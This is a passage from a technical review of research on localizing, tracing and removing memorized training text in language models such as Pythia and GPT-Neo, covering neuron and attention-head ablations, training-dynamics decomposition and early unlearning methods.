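Slimming and Hard Concrete come from network pruning, which removes parts of a network to make it smaller. Slimming multiplies each activation by a number $m_i$ and trains these multipliers, with the model's own weights frozen, to minimize

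$$\ell(m)+\lambda\sum_i |m_i|,$$

where $\ell(m)$ is the loss on the text and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty pushes multipliers towards zero, so only neurons that help keep the loss low retain large ones. Many end up at intermediate values such as 0.4, although the benchmarks treat a neuron as either selected or not. Hard Concrete reduces this mismatch by using random multipliers that are usually close to 0 or 1.

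The table gives the recall, in percent, for text injected into 0.1 percent of the neurons. The methods select either the same number of neurons or five times as many.

| Method | 2.8B, same number | 2.8B, five times | 6.9B, same number | 6.9B, five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 48.5 | 86.7 | 46.4 | 82.3 |
| Slimming | 48.3 | 73.9 | 48.5 | 71.0 |
| Activations | 21.6 | 52.5 | 34.0 | 59.5 |
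| Integrated gradients | 18.0 | 30.2 | 29.3 | 39.6 |
| Zero-out | 16.5 | 26.6 | not run | not run |
| Random choice | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

All five methods are far better than chance, but recall doesn't count wrong selections. Hard Concrete finds 82 percent of the trained neurons in the 6.9B model when it may select five times as many neurons as were trained, so only about one in six of its selections is right. The task is also harder when the text is spread over more neurons. When 1 percent of the neurons are trained and Hard Concrete selects that same number, its recall in the 6.9B model falls to 36.8 percent.

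INJ tests whether a method can find a text that researchers have forced into a small set of neurons. Ordinary training may distribute text differently. The benchmark also assumes that every trained neuron contributes to the result, which Chang and colleagues acknowledge they cannot guarantee. It does not test whether the neurons are also used for other texts.

For INJ, the code that Chang and colleagues released lists the older "v0" version of the deduplicated 2.8B model, but the current version of the 6.9B model. Anyone repeating the 2.8B experiment should therefore load the v0 files.

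### DEL: switching off what the method finds

The DEL benchmark uses text that the models memorized during their original training. Chang and colleagues started from 102,400 Pythia training sequences and gave the model 32 tokens of each. They kept a text if the model got at least 90 percent of the next 48 tokens right under teacher forcing and its greedy continuation was within 20 character edits of the original. After removing repetitive text and near-duplicates, they had 505 texts for each model. They used five to tune the methods and 500 to test them.

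For each target text, they switched off the selected neurons in every layer except the lowest, where ablation damages all memorized text. They then measured token accuracy on the target, token accuracy on the other memorized texts, and perplexity on 2,048 ordinary passages from the Pile. The table shows the changes when 0.5 percent of neurons are off, with accuracy in percentage points.

| Neurons selected by | 2.8B: target | 2.8B: other memorized texts | 2.8B: perplexity | 6.9B: target | 6.9B: other memorized texts | 6.9B: perplexity |
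|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | −53.2 | −10.5 | +0.56 | −57.7 | −14.7 | +0.52 |
| Slimming | −45.1 | −7.0 | +0.49 | −48.7 | −11.3 | +0.58 |
| Integrated gradients | −30.3 | −2.1 | +0.18 | −32.3 | −4.9 | +0.37 |
| Zero-out | −25.9 | −2.5 | +0.35 | not run | not run | not run |
| Activations | −25.5 | −6.1 | +0.20 | −26.8 | −8.1 | +0.45 |
| Random choice | −0.3 | −0.3 | +0.02 | −0.2 | −0.2 | +0.02 |

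The output clearly depends on the neurons that these methods find. Turning off the neurons that Hard Concrete selects lowers the 6.9B model's accuracy on the target from 99.7 to 42 percent. Much of the remaining accuracy may come from ordinary prediction, which would give about a third on its own.

Choosing neurons at random is a weak baseline, however, because most neurons contribute little to any one text. The Activations method, a stronger baseline, picks the neurons with the largest contributions without checking whether they help to predict the right token, and it still achieves almost half of Hard Concrete's effect on the target. A large part of the drop therefore comes from removing any neurons that are very active on the text.

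Zero-out does surprisingly badly, given that it scores each neuron by the same kind of ablation that the benchmark uses. It tests neurons one at a time, so it underrates those whose role other neurons can fill. Chang and colleagues think the two pruning methods, Slimming and Hard Concrete, do better because they adjust all the multipliers together. For Pythia, these two lead in both INJ and DEL, but the order of the other three methods changes. Activations beats integrated gradients in the INJ table above and loses to it in DEL, although the researchers say that the two benchmarks rank the five methods consistently.

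### Why other texts suffer

Hard Concrete erases the most target text but also damages the most other text. Integrated gradients look more precise, but they also remove less. It is fairer to compare the methods where they have about the same effect on the target:

| Method | Neurons off, 6.9B | Target | Other memorized texts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 0.1% | −29.2 | −3.8 | +0.16 |
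| Integrated gradients | 0.5% | −32.3 | −4.9 | +0.37 |
| Activations | 0.5% | −26.8 | −8.1 | +0.45 |

In this comparison, Hard Concrete is at least as precise as integrated gradients in the 6.9B model, with a fifth as many neurons. In the 2.8B model, integrated gradients still does less damage to other memorized text.

An average loss of 14.7 points on the other texts is not small, since it amounts to seven wrong tokens in a 48-token continuation. The average doesn't show how the damage is distributed. It could be even, in which case none of those texts would still pass an exact-match test, or it could be concentrated, in which case about a quarter of them might be as badly damaged as the target while the rest were intact.

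Switching off 0.5 percent of neurons to remove a single memorized text also makes the 6.9B model worse at predicting ordinary text. Its perplexity rises from 5.24 to 5.76, above the intact 2.8B model's 5.58.

One explanation is that related texts share neurons. In GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, Chang and colleagues found that removing one postal address also damaged the model's recall of other addresses, and removing a quotation from a poem damaged its recall of quotations from Shakespeare and the Bible. The methods also failed to separate the order of the planets from the order of the zodiac signs. In these cases, the neurons may hold something the texts have in common, such as the format of an address.

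Shared subject matter cannot explain the rise in perplexity on random passages. This suggests that some of the neurons have a more general function, such as promoting common words. Others may have been selected by mistake, as often happened in INJ, although they would have to be more important than average neurons to have such a large effect.

A researcher could run the search on two unrelated texts and count the neurons selected for both. If each selection were a random 0.5 percent of the neurons in 31 layers of the 6.9B model, it would contain roughly 2,500 neurons, and the two selections would share about 13. An overlap of several hundred would mean that the search selects the same general-purpose neurons regardless of the text.

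Chang and colleagues also tested whether a text is concentrated in one layer. In GPT-2 XL, switching off about 300 neurons spread over 47 layers removed much more of the target text than switching off 300 in any single layer above the lowest. With two of the methods, even switching off 1,500 neurons in one layer removed less than switching off the 300 spread-out ones, except in the bottom layers, where it also badly damaged other texts. This is good evidence that no single layer's neurons hold the whole text. It does not show that all layers matter equally, because the spread-out selection takes only the few best neurons from each layer.

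None of these tests covers attention heads, and they ablate neurons only by setting their activations to zero. An alternative is to replace an activation with its average over many texts, which removes the information about this text but keeps the neuron's usual contribution.

### Gradients and a rare-word head in GPT-Neo

In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) included attention heads in their search. They studied GPT-Neo 125M, which was trained on the Pile, like Pythia. After filtering out common boilerplate, they had 13,450 paragraphs of 100 tokens each. Given the first 50 tokens, the model reproduced the other 50 exactly for 442 paragraphs. They compared these with 12,422 paragraphs for which the model got at most ten tokens right before its first error.

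They began by replacing one prompt token at a time with a random one. In the text of a newsletter sign-up form, changing the word "email" about 20 tokens before the end of the prompt cut the exact match by 45 tokens. Few words had such a large effect, and on average, changing a token altered the continuations of memorized paragraphs less than those of unmemorized ones.

Counting only up to the first error exaggerates some of these effects. In another sign-up form, the original continuation begins "three actions in your inbox every week". After the change, the model writes "03 in your inbox every week" and then returns to the memorized text. The exact match is zero, although the model still reproduces nearly all of the paragraph.

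Stoehr and colleagues then computed the gradient of the loss for every weight, which measures how much a small change in the weight would change the loss. They took the largest absolute value in each component of each layer. Gradients for memorized paragraphs were smaller overall, as one would expect when the loss is already low, but relatively more of the gradient was in the lower layers. (The abstract says that lower-layer gradients are larger for memorized text, while a figure caption says they are smaller in absolute terms. The relative statement fits the detailed results best.)

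Attention head 2 in layer 1 stood out. When the model starts on the continuation, this head attends mostly to the rarest words in the prompt. Across the frequency ranks within a paragraph, the correlation between frequency and attention was −0.97. Stoehr and colleagues suggest that the model might identify a paragraph by its set of rare words and use that set to look up the rest.

The evidence for a "memorization head" is weaker than the name suggests. The correlation covers all paragraphs, so the head attends to rare words whether or not the model has memorized the text. The correlation also uses totals for each rank, which averages out most of the variation between individual words. When the researchers tried interchange interventions, the results pointed to other components.

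They also tested whether their choice of weights matters by training the model to forget the memorized paragraphs. Ten steps of training on only the 0.1 percent of weights with the largest gradients worked better than training all weights, and did less damage to other paragraphs. The same training on a random 0.1 percent failed. This control is limited because Adam's first step moves every selected weight about equally, so the loss changes most when those weights have large gradients. The result shows that these weights are an efficient place to intervene, but the paragraph could still be stored elsewhere.

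GPT-Neo's training data is known, so researchers could count how often a paragraph occurs in it, but they could not establish when the model trained on that paragraph. With Pythia, they could examine the same attention head in the last checkpoint before the model first trained on a text. If the head already attended to rare words, that would be a general ability the model later used to recite the text, and the text itself would have to be stored in weights that changed afterwards. Without that comparison, differences between memorized and non-memorized paragraphs could also reflect the kind of text, because many of the memorized examples are sign-up forms, trademark notices and web code. Stoehr and colleagues say their methods could be applied to Pythia.

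### Detecting memorization from activations

Slonski (2024), in *Detecting Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked the easier question of whether one can tell from a model's activations that it is reciting. Slonski collected 100 texts that Pythia 1B had memorized, such as speeches, licences and Bible passages, and paired each with a similar text it had not memorized, which gave 10,000 labelled tokens. A single neuron in layer 10 separated the two groups with 99 percent accuracy.

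Slonski then used another neuron from the same layer to label two million tokens of web text, and trained small classifiers, called probes, on the model's activations. The probes reached 99.9 percent accuracy, but that figure mostly measures agreement with the neuron that supplied the labels, because Slonski did not check the text against Pythia's training data. Accuracy was also close to 100 percent on the paired texts, which is a more relevant result.

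A probe may detect something that usually accompanies memorization rather than memorization itself. One value in Pythia's residual stream, number 1668, falls as the model becomes more certain of the next token, with a correlation of about −0.7. It also separates memorized from unmemorized text, but it responds the same way when the model copies a phrase from its prompt. Slonski tried to avoid such signals by including repeated text and simple patterns among the unmemorized examples.

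The probes still made mistakes. When Slonski placed five memorized speeches before an unmemorized one, the average probe score for the unmemorized speech's first tokens rose from 0 to 25 out of 100 in the last layer, and from 0.2 to 52 in layer 9. The model's predictions hardly changed, so the activity that the probe detects can appear without recitation. Short stock phrases such as "Click here to" also triggered the probe.

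Slonski then subtracted the probe's direction from the activations, with strengths chosen by an automated search. The loss on memorized text rose to about the level of unmemorized text, while the loss on unmemorized text barely changed. In Martin Luther King's line about children who will "one day live in a nation", the model's top choice became "house" instead of "nation". This is evidence that the output depends on the direction. But the same direction works for speeches, licences and Bible verses, so it cannot be where any one of them is stored.

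### Later searches

Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025), in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, searched for circuits instead of neurons. A circuit is a small set of connections between heads and feed-forward layers that performs a task almost as well as the whole network. They returned to GPT-Neo 125M and found 4,047 Wikipedia passages that it reproduces perfectly. They shortened each prompt until the model's output diverged from the memorized text, to study the point where it either starts reciting or doesn't.

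The resulting circuits contained at most 5 percent of the model's connections and kept at least 85 percent of its performance on the task. Circuits that could start a recitation could also continue one, but not the reverse. Circuits that prevented recitation also worked on code, emails and web pages, which suggests that they are not specific to particular texts. The examples come from formulaic biographies, so the results call for some caution. In one example, the memorized choice after "is a South Korean fencer" is a full stop and the alternative is "who". A circuit for that decision may reflect the usual form of short encyclopedia entries more than memory.

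Dentan and colleagues used their attention-based classifiers to find which regions of Pythia help identify memorized text. These were short-range connections in the last layers, which they believe control the exact choice of tokens. This does not necessarily conflict with the early head in GPT-Neo, since a passage could be identified in the early layers and its exact wording determined in the late ones. But a region can help a classifier recognize memorized text without being necessary for the model to produce it.

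Suppressing memorized text can easily be mistaken for finding where a model stores it. In *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering*, Suri, Anand and Bhaskar (2025) reduced recitation of the openings of 40 well-known books in Gemma, an open model from Google, by adding fixed vectors to its activations. They chose the vectors at random from a large set of learned features, without looking for any connected with the books. A strong enough disturbance may interrupt a recitation wherever it is applied, so random controls should match an intervention's strength as well as the number of components it changes.

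*Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Hakimi, Lei and colleagues, 2026) gives an example based on the first sentence of *Pride and Prejudice*. Switching off one neuron leaves the continuation unchanged, but rewriting its output vector stops the recitation. The edit aims to make the neuron suppress the next word 20 times as strongly as it previously promoted it, though it achieves only part of that. The neuron is therefore a good place to intervene, even though the model did not depend on it for the recitation.

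Hakimi and colleagues also found 6,831 passages that OLMo-7B seemed to have memorized under teacher forcing. Only 634 of them passed when the model had to generate the text itself, even with small deviations allowed. A localization study that skips the generation test may mostly examine text that the model cannot recite.

### One localization from start to verdict

Suppose a researcher wants to locate one of the DEL collection's texts within Pythia 6.9B, a notice from the copyright page of Arcade Publishing's books that gives the address of its sales department. The researcher first gives the model a 32-token prompt to confirm that it still generates the notice on the machine used for the test. The researcher then searches the training data for exact and near copies, because other publishers may use almost the same wording.

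The researcher runs Hard Concrete and selects the top 0.1 percent of neurons in each layer except the lowest, about 500 in all. Switching them off gives a result for the notice, but several controls are necessary to interpret it:

1. **Random neurons.** For each selected neuron, draw another from the same layer with a similar average contribution on the notice. Repeat this 100 times to see how much the result varies.
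2. **Other memorized texts.** Test related ones, such as other publishers' notices, separately from unrelated ones, such as a Bible verse.
3. **Unmemorized text that is equally predictable.** This is hard to find because memorized text has almost no loss. One solution is to put a new passage in the prompt and let the model begin it again, so that it can predict nearly every token by copying.
4. **Other sentences with the same next word.** Hakimi and colleagues use this control to check whether an edit has damaged a word, such as "Street", wherever it occurs.

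The accuracies below are invented, but they are plausible given the DEL results:

| Text | All neurons on | Selected neurons off | Random neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Arcade notice | 100% | 65% | 97% |
| Other publishers' notices | 99% | 78% | 97% |
| Unrelated memorized texts | 99% | 96% | 98% |
| New passage, copied from the prompt | 98% | 97% | 97% |
| Other sentences in which "Street" comes next | 90% | 88% | 89% |

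The model depends on these neurons to recite the notice, since removing equally active ones has much less effect. Copying still works without them, and the word "Street" is nearly unaffected, so they are not simply neurons for confident prediction. They are best described as helping the model produce publishers' notices, not only this one, so a developer who removed them to delete one address would damage others.

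If accuracy on the copied passage had also fallen to 65 percent, the search would have found neurons required for high-confidence predictions in general. If accuracy had fallen only on the Arcade notice, the researcher would have good evidence that the neurons were specific to it, though only in comparison with the other texts tested. A single notice provides just 48 tokens, so the researcher would need to repeat the procedure on many texts before drawing conclusions about how Pythia stores them.

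## Following memorized text through training, layer by layer

Pythia's checkpoints let researchers study how training leads a model to memorize a text, whereas searching the finished model can show only which neurons and heads it needs to recite that text. At each checkpoint, they can calculate how a training update would change the model's loss on a particular text, and which parts of the update, in which layers, would lower or raise that loss. Eichin and colleagues did this for six Pythia models with 160M to 6.9B parameters, all trained on deduplicated data. They conclude that training on a memorized text changes the weights in an unusually favourable direction for that text, and that training on everything else keeps erasing the model's memory of texts with many copies.

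### Splitting the change in loss

A training update adds several contributions together. Each sequence in the batch supplies one. Adam, the optimizer, adds its running average of earlier gradients, known as the first moment. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly, supplies the last. Eichin, Du and colleagues (2025), in *ExPLAIND*, showed how to divide the change in a text's loss among these sources. If $\theta_s$ stands for the model's weights at step $s$ and $\ell(\theta_s;x)$ for its loss on text $x$, then

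$$\ell(\theta_{s+1};x)-\ell(\theta_s;x)=\sum_{\rho} I_s^{\rho}(x),\qquad I_s^{\rho}(x)=-\lVert\Phi_s(x)\rVert\,\lVert u_s^{\rho}\rVert\,\cos\!\left(\Phi_s(x),u_s^{\rho}\right).$$

The sum runs over the sources $\rho$. Each source's influence $I$ is minus the product of three factors:

- Sensitivity, $\lVert\Phi_s(x)\rVert$, measures how strongly the loss on the text reacts to changes in the weights.
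- Update size, $\lVert u_s^{\rho}\rVert$, measures how far the source moves the weights. The vector $u_s^{\rho}$ lists what the optimizer subtracts from each weight because of that source.
- Alignment, the cosine, measures how well the direction of the movement suits the text. At 1, the movement lowers the loss as fast as possible for its size. At 0 it has no effect, and below 0 it raises the loss, so the model starts to forget the text.

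The vector $\Phi_s(x)$ is the gradient of the loss on the text, averaged along the straight line from the old weights to the new ones:

$$\Phi_s(x)=\int_0^1\nabla_\theta\,\ell\big(\theta_s+t(\theta_{s+1}-\theta_s);x\big)\,dt.$$

The gradient changes as the weights move, so averaging it along the line makes the sum exact. In practice, *ExPLAIND* averages over 100 points. For a small transformer trained on modular arithmetic, this reproduced all of the model's answers, while using 10 points reproduced only 75 percent.

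Here is an invented example with two weights and a text for which $\Phi=(4,3)$, a vector of length 5:

| Source | Subtracted from weight 1 | Subtracted from weight 2 | Update size | Alignment | Influence on the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The text itself | 0.005 | 0.030 | 0.0304 | 0.72 | −0.11 |
| Other training data | −0.020 | 0.010 | 0.0224 | −0.45 | +0.05 |
| Weight decay | −0.001 | −0.002 | 0.0022 | −0.89 | +0.01 |
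| Total | −0.016 | 0.038 | | | −0.05 |

The influence of the text itself is $-5\times0.0304\times0.72=-0.11$, and the three contributions together lower the loss by 0.05. If the next batch doesn't contain the text and the other two contributions stay the same, the loss rises by 0.06, which cancels the earlier drop.

Researchers can also break down the influences by weight, and therefore by layer. Suppose weight 1 is in layer 0 and weight 2 is in layer 1. Other training data then raises the loss by 0.08 through layer 0 and lowers it by 0.03 through layer 1, which the total of +0.05 doesn't show.

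The text's alignment with its own update is below 1 because Adam divides each weight's gradient by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. In the example, the text's gradient is larger on weight 1, but other texts have recently produced large gradients on that weight. Adam divides weight 1's gradient by 8 and weight 2's by 1, so weight 2 moves six times as far. Without this rescaling, every text's alignment with its own update would be close to 1.

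### Simulated updates instead of the real ones

Applying the formula to Pythia's actual training would require the weights before and after every update, but EleutherAI saved them at only 154 points. Eichin and colleagues therefore simulated one update at each of 33 checkpoints between steps 0 and 130,000. Each simulated batch had 1,024 sequences from the end of the training data, plus the texts under study. Because they inserted the texts themselves, they didn't need to find the batches that originally contained them. They took this technique from *Copy First, Translate Later* (Körner, Matveev and colleagues, 2026).

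For each model, they used the same 128 sequences as for the early classifier (32 recited, 32 recollected and two control groups of 32), each cut to its first 64 tokens.

The calculation is exact only for the simulated updates. It estimates what the model would have gained from a text at step 10,000, not what it gained from the copies it trained on. *ExPLAIND* had used the same shortcut with 37 checkpoints of EuroLLM, a multilingual model with 1.7 billion parameters. The influences in that study added up to the simulated change in loss with an average error of less than one part in 10,000. This confirms the arithmetic, but it doesn't show that a few dozen simulated updates represent a whole training run.

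Adam's internal state was also missing. To rescale gradients as Adam does, the researchers needed its second moment, a running average of squared gradients over roughly the last 20 steps. Small batches have noisier gradients, so simply squaring those would give values that are too high. They instead computed gradients for 256 separate sequences and, for each weight, combined the mean $\bar g$ and variance $s^2$ of these gradients:

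$$\hat v=\max\!\left(\bar g^2-\frac{s^2}{256},\,0\right)+\frac{s^2}{1024}.$$

This estimates the squared gradient of a full batch of 1,024. They expect the resulting update to be off by about 4 percent, or up to 10 percent if extreme gradients are common. By comparison, Adam's own average fluctuates by about 30 percent.

Leaving out the first moment is a more serious simplification. With Pythia's settings, each update gives the current batch a weight of one tenth and the running average of earlier batches nine tenths. Those batches also contained ordinary text, so their effect might resemble that of a fresh batch. But in EuroLLM, the influence of the first moment kept changing sign between checkpoints. Eichin and colleagues acknowledge that omitting the first moment and estimating the second could both bias their results.

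Another problem is that their loss covers all 64 tokens, including the 32-token prompt. Once a model can recite the continuation, most of the remaining loss is on the prompt. The results from late in training may therefore reflect how the model learns prompts as much as how it learns to recite continuations.

### Learning and forgetting

In Pythia 1B, the loss on recited texts separated from the loss on the controls by step 256, earlier than it did for recollected texts. Sensitivity and update size followed similar trends in all four groups, but self-alignment differed. For most of training, self-alignment was 0.3 to 0.4 for recited texts, about 0.25 for recollected texts and about 0.18 for both control groups. Eichin and colleagues describe the recited value as more than twice that of the controls, which is true only towards the top of the range.

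They say that self-alignment makes memorization possible. Self-alignment could also reflect the kind of text, because the memorized groups had higher values from the beginning of training, when the model had hardly learned anything. Some texts may have gradients that Adam's rescaling distorts less. Self-alignment would still be useful for prediction, and it is one of the features in the early classifier, but a high value doesn't show that the model has already stored the text.

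Until step 128, updates from other training data helped the model predict the recited texts. From step 256, they made its predictions of these texts worse, and the alignment between other data and the recited texts became more negative until the end of training. Weight decay also made these predictions worse throughout training. For recollected texts and both control groups, the alignment with other data stayed near zero for most of training.

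Eichin and colleagues use this difference to explain why recited texts need many copies. In their account, other updates keep overwriting what the model has learned about a recited text, and each new copy restores it. What the model learns about a recollected text lies in directions that other updates hardly affect, so a few copies are enough.

Their measurements of sensitivity and update size offer a possible reason. Recited texts had the highest sensitivity but the smallest updates. Both numbers come largely from the text's own gradient, sensitivity before Adam rescales it and update size after, so that gradient must fall mostly on weights that Adam scales down. These are the weights that other text has been changing most, which would leave recited texts especially exposed to overwriting.

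The choice of texts makes this explanation less certain. A recollected text has few copies and the finished model can still reproduce it, so the selection favours texts that other updates did not erase. Rare texts that a model learned and then forgot are missing from the comparison. The controls cannot replace them, because the model never memorized the controls and so has little to forget about them.

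About one in twelve of the sequences that the earliest tested 12B checkpoint could reproduce are missing from the finished model's list of memorized sequences. Researchers could make the same comparison for smaller models. The explanation would be much more convincing if other data worked strongly against the forgotten rare texts but not against the ones that stayed memorized.

In larger models, weight decay and training on other data did less to erase recited texts from the lower layers. In the largest models, weight decay slightly helped keep them there, on average. This fits the finding that larger models memorize more.

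### Which layers change

In Pythia 1B, the loss on memorized texts was most sensitive to changes in the lower layers throughout training. Self-alignment was also highest there. Other training data worked against recited texts mainly in layers 0 to 3, especially late in training. The model therefore learns and forgets these texts most easily in the same layers.

The MLP weights contributed more than any other type to the self-alignment of memorized texts, and about half as much for the controls. For recollected texts, the input embeddings, which turn each token into its initial list of numbers, contributed about as much as the MLPs. The attention weights that determine what each head looks for and what information it passes on also contributed much more for memorized texts than for controls.

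MLPs contribute more than attention partly because they have about twice as many weights. Their lead also isn't specific to memorization. When *ExPLAIND* applied the method to ordinary text in EuroLLM, MLPs again accounted for most of the early improvement, and attention became more important later. The difference between memorized texts and controls is better evidence that MLPs have a special role in memorization, because the model processes both groups with the same weights.

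### Setting the most influential weights to zero

Eichin and colleagues then tested whether the model relies on the weights they had identified. For each weight, they added up its self-influence over the 64 memorized texts and all checkpoints up to a given step. In the finished model, they set to zero the weights with the most negative totals, since these weights had lowered the loss most.

The researchers' first attempt mostly selected input embeddings, and removing them damaged the control texts as much as the memorized ones. Evidently, a weight can receive large updates during training without recitation depending on it, so they left the embeddings out of the main experiment.

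With scores from the first 2,000 steps, setting 0.02 percent of the remaining weights to zero (about 160,000 of the 805 million in the model's layers) made almost all of the sampled texts unextractable in Pythia 1B. With scores from later in training, 0.002 percent (about 16,000) was enough. These percentages follow the paper's appendix, which describes the original figures of 0.0002 and 0.00002 as fractions, although the main text makes them look like percentages. Loss on the control texts rose by less than 0.1 in the smaller ablations, and only the largest ones broke the model. The method also worked in the other models up to 2.8B, though the right number of weights varied.

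This is good evidence that recitation depends on the selected weights. It is unclear how specific those weights are to the 64 texts, because the researchers selected and tested them on the same texts and report no results for other memorized texts. They compared the weights with a random set of the same size, which is as weak a baseline here as in the neuron experiments. The exact-match test also exaggerates how much the model forgot, because a model that still predicted 90 percent of tokens correctly, with evenly spread errors, would pass on only about two of the 64 texts.

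A larger sample would help. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) uses 20,000 memorized sequences for each Pythia model and tests prompts of 16, 32 and 50 tokens. It reports that pruning redundant attention heads suppresses recitation.

### A single attention head

Most of the weights that Eichin and colleagues removed were in attention layers, even though the MLPs had contributed most to self-alignment. Updates from one recited text also tended to help the model predict other recited texts. Until about step 20,000, this shared effect came largely from attention in the lower layers. The researchers therefore chose the three attention layers where it was strongest and switched off their attention heads one at a time.

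Switching off a single head usually made little difference, but switching off head 0 in layer 0 of Pythia 1B left only five of the 32 recited texts and one of the 32 recollected texts extractable. Switching off one head was also enough in the smaller models, in line with earlier evidence for an influential low-layer head in a small GPT-Neo model. The same search found no such head in the models with 1.4B or more parameters, where the shared effect was strongest in higher layers.

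Removing this single head takes out about 2.1 million weights, 13 times as many as the larger of the two sets above. It also did more damage. Loss on the control texts rose by about 0.25, a 28 percent increase in perplexity, while Chang and colleagues' most effective neuron ablation in Pythia 6.9B raised perplexity by only 10 percent.

Pythia 1B has unusually few heads, with eight per layer compared with 16 in the 1.4B model, so removing one head takes away a larger share of the layer. This may help explain why the effect disappears at 1.4B, but it cannot be the whole reason, because the 410M model also has 16 heads per layer.

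### Storage or a shared route?

The attention result seems to conflict with the finding that memorized texts affect mainly the MLPs. One explanation is that the MLPs hold information about particular texts, while the early attention head supplies the context they all need. Removing the head would then stop many recitations without deleting any text.

The researchers' ranking favours weights that help with many texts. It adds up each weight's influence over all 64 texts, so a weight that matters for only one text needs 64 times as much influence there to rank as high as a weight that helps with all of them. MLP weights specific to single texts could therefore be essential and still rank too low for removal.

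Pythia's design makes a head in the first layer a likely shared route for memorized text. Attention and MLP run in parallel, so the first MLP receives only the current token, as Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) point out in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*. The next layer therefore gets all its information about earlier tokens from the first layer's attention. They found that removing the first layer severely damaged prediction, whereas removing middle layers did surprisingly little harm. They also found that early attention concentrates on the last few tokens, which are the ones a recitation needs to keep track of.

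Körner and colleagues provide indirect evidence that early attention controls copying. They trained a 1.7B model on nine languages and asked it to translate single words, which it often copied instead. The same decomposition identified the attention value weights in layers 0 to 2, which determine what information the heads pass on. Doubling these weights nearly tripled copying in the final checkpoint. Halving them reduced copying of the word to be translated and lowered translation accuracy by less than four percentage points. But halving them had little effect on copying from the other examples in the prompt, so these weights don't control every kind of copying.

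That model could repeat words with 94 percent accuracy after 9.5 billion tokens, which corresponds to about step 4,500 in Pythia. The timing fits the idea that recitation uses a copying ability learned early in training. Eichin and colleagues mention copying as a possible parallel but did not test whether head 0 performs it. Huang and colleagues' experiment also fits the idea, since a 160M model with frozen attention heads could still learn frequently inserted passages.

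Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025), in *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution*, instead concluded that memorization comes mainly from attention in later layers. They changed one layer at a time so that each position could attend only to itself, in Pythia models from 1.4B to 12B and two GPT-Neo models. Changing a later layer reduced recitation with little loss on standard tests, though less so in larger models. Changing an early layer usually made the model incoherent.

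The two studies overlap less than they seem to, because Menta and colleagues start with the 1.4B model, where the single-head effect has already disappeared, and disable all of a layer's heads at once. If the model can no longer write coherent text, its failure to recite is not evidence about memory. Changing the first layer sometimes left the model unable to generate coherent text even though its scores on standard tests stayed high. Changing later layers lowered scores on reasoning questions less than scores on tests of language understanding.

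Researchers could run two experiments to test whether head 0 stores the memorized text or is a route shared by many texts. First, they could switch the head off and have the model repeat an unfamiliar passage from the prompt. If the model fails at this too, the head has a general role in copying. Second, they could choose a text whose first copy or near-copy appears in training after step 100,000, and replace the final model's head 0 with the version from step 100,000. If the model still recites the text, the head does not store it. A failure would be harder to interpret because the old head may not work with the new weights, although Körner and colleagues found that layers from different checkpoints can work together without further training.

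### Three proposed phases

Eichin and colleagues divide the development of memorization into three phases:

| Steps | Share of training | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 5,000 | First 3.5% | Loss falls quickly on all groups, and the model learns basic grammar and many tokens of the texts that it will memorize. |
| About 5,000 to 20,000 | 3.5% to 14% | The influences settle into stable patterns, and predictions of which texts the model will memorize become accurate. |
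| After about 20,000 | Last 86% | The model mostly maintains and refines what it has learned. |

They conclude that memorization develops alongside general language ability, not after it. They measure that ability with BLiMP, which tests whether the model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical ungrammatical one. BLiMP scores plateau at around step 10,000 according to the paper's results, but at around step 5,000 according to its discussion. The second boundary is also approximate, because from step 10,000 on they examined only one checkpoint every 10,000 steps.

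The proposed phases describe how the sampled texts developed on average and don't show when the model learned each one. Slightly fewer than half of the memorized texts were extractable halfway through training, so many became fully reproducible only during the phase the researchers call maintenance. Leybzon and Kervadec also found that a model forgets and relearns many sequences late in training but tends to retain those it can reproduce early.

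Most of the sampled texts' recorded positions also come after step 20,000. If a text has no earlier copies or close variants, the first two phases can only prepare the model to learn it. Researchers could check how much the last phase adds by aligning the loss curves to each text's first appearance instead of to the start of training. A drop in loss at that point would show that the model was still learning new texts, even if its general method of reciting them had formed much earlier.

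## Removing memorized text and testing the removal

Eichin and colleagues stopped Pythia 1B from reproducing almost all of 64 texts by setting a small fraction of its weights to zero, but they tested only those texts. A developer who has promised to delete someone's address from a model needs stronger evidence that the model no longer produces the address, even when given prompts that weren't used in the removal, and that it has kept its other abilities. Many methods can stop one prompt from producing one continuation, but researchers who try other prompts or other ways of generating text usually recover some of the text the method was supposed to remove.

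The ideal result is the model that training would have produced without the text. Retraining a large model for every deletion request is far too expensive, so researchers edit the finished model instead, which they call unlearning. Some have a narrower goal, such as Hakimi and colleagues, who want to stop a given prompt from producing a given continuation and explicitly don't claim to remove the underlying information. Suppressing the output may satisfy a company that wants fewer accidental quotations, but it's a poor basis for telling someone that their data are gone.

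### How the methods work

Gradient ascent runs training in reverse. It changes the weights $\theta$ to raise the loss $\ell$ on a text $x$:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta;x),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The loss has no upper limit, so too many steps will wreck the model. Researchers can limit the damage by stopping early or, as Stoehr and colleagues did, by updating only the 0.1 percent of weights with the largest gradients (sparse fine-tuning).

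Neuron pruning switches off the neurons that a localization method selects, as in Chang and colleagues' DEL benchmark. Each neuron in Pythia 2.8B has 2,560 input weights and 2,560 output weights, and switching it off disables all of them, including any that help the model predict other text. Weight masking sets individual weights to zero, so it can cut one of a neuron's connections and keep the rest.

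Other methods leave the memorized text in the model but train the model not to reproduce it. *ParaPO* (2025), for example, trains a model to prefer paraphrases to the memorized wording. A variant lets the model quote when its instructions allow it.

### Seventeen methods on small models

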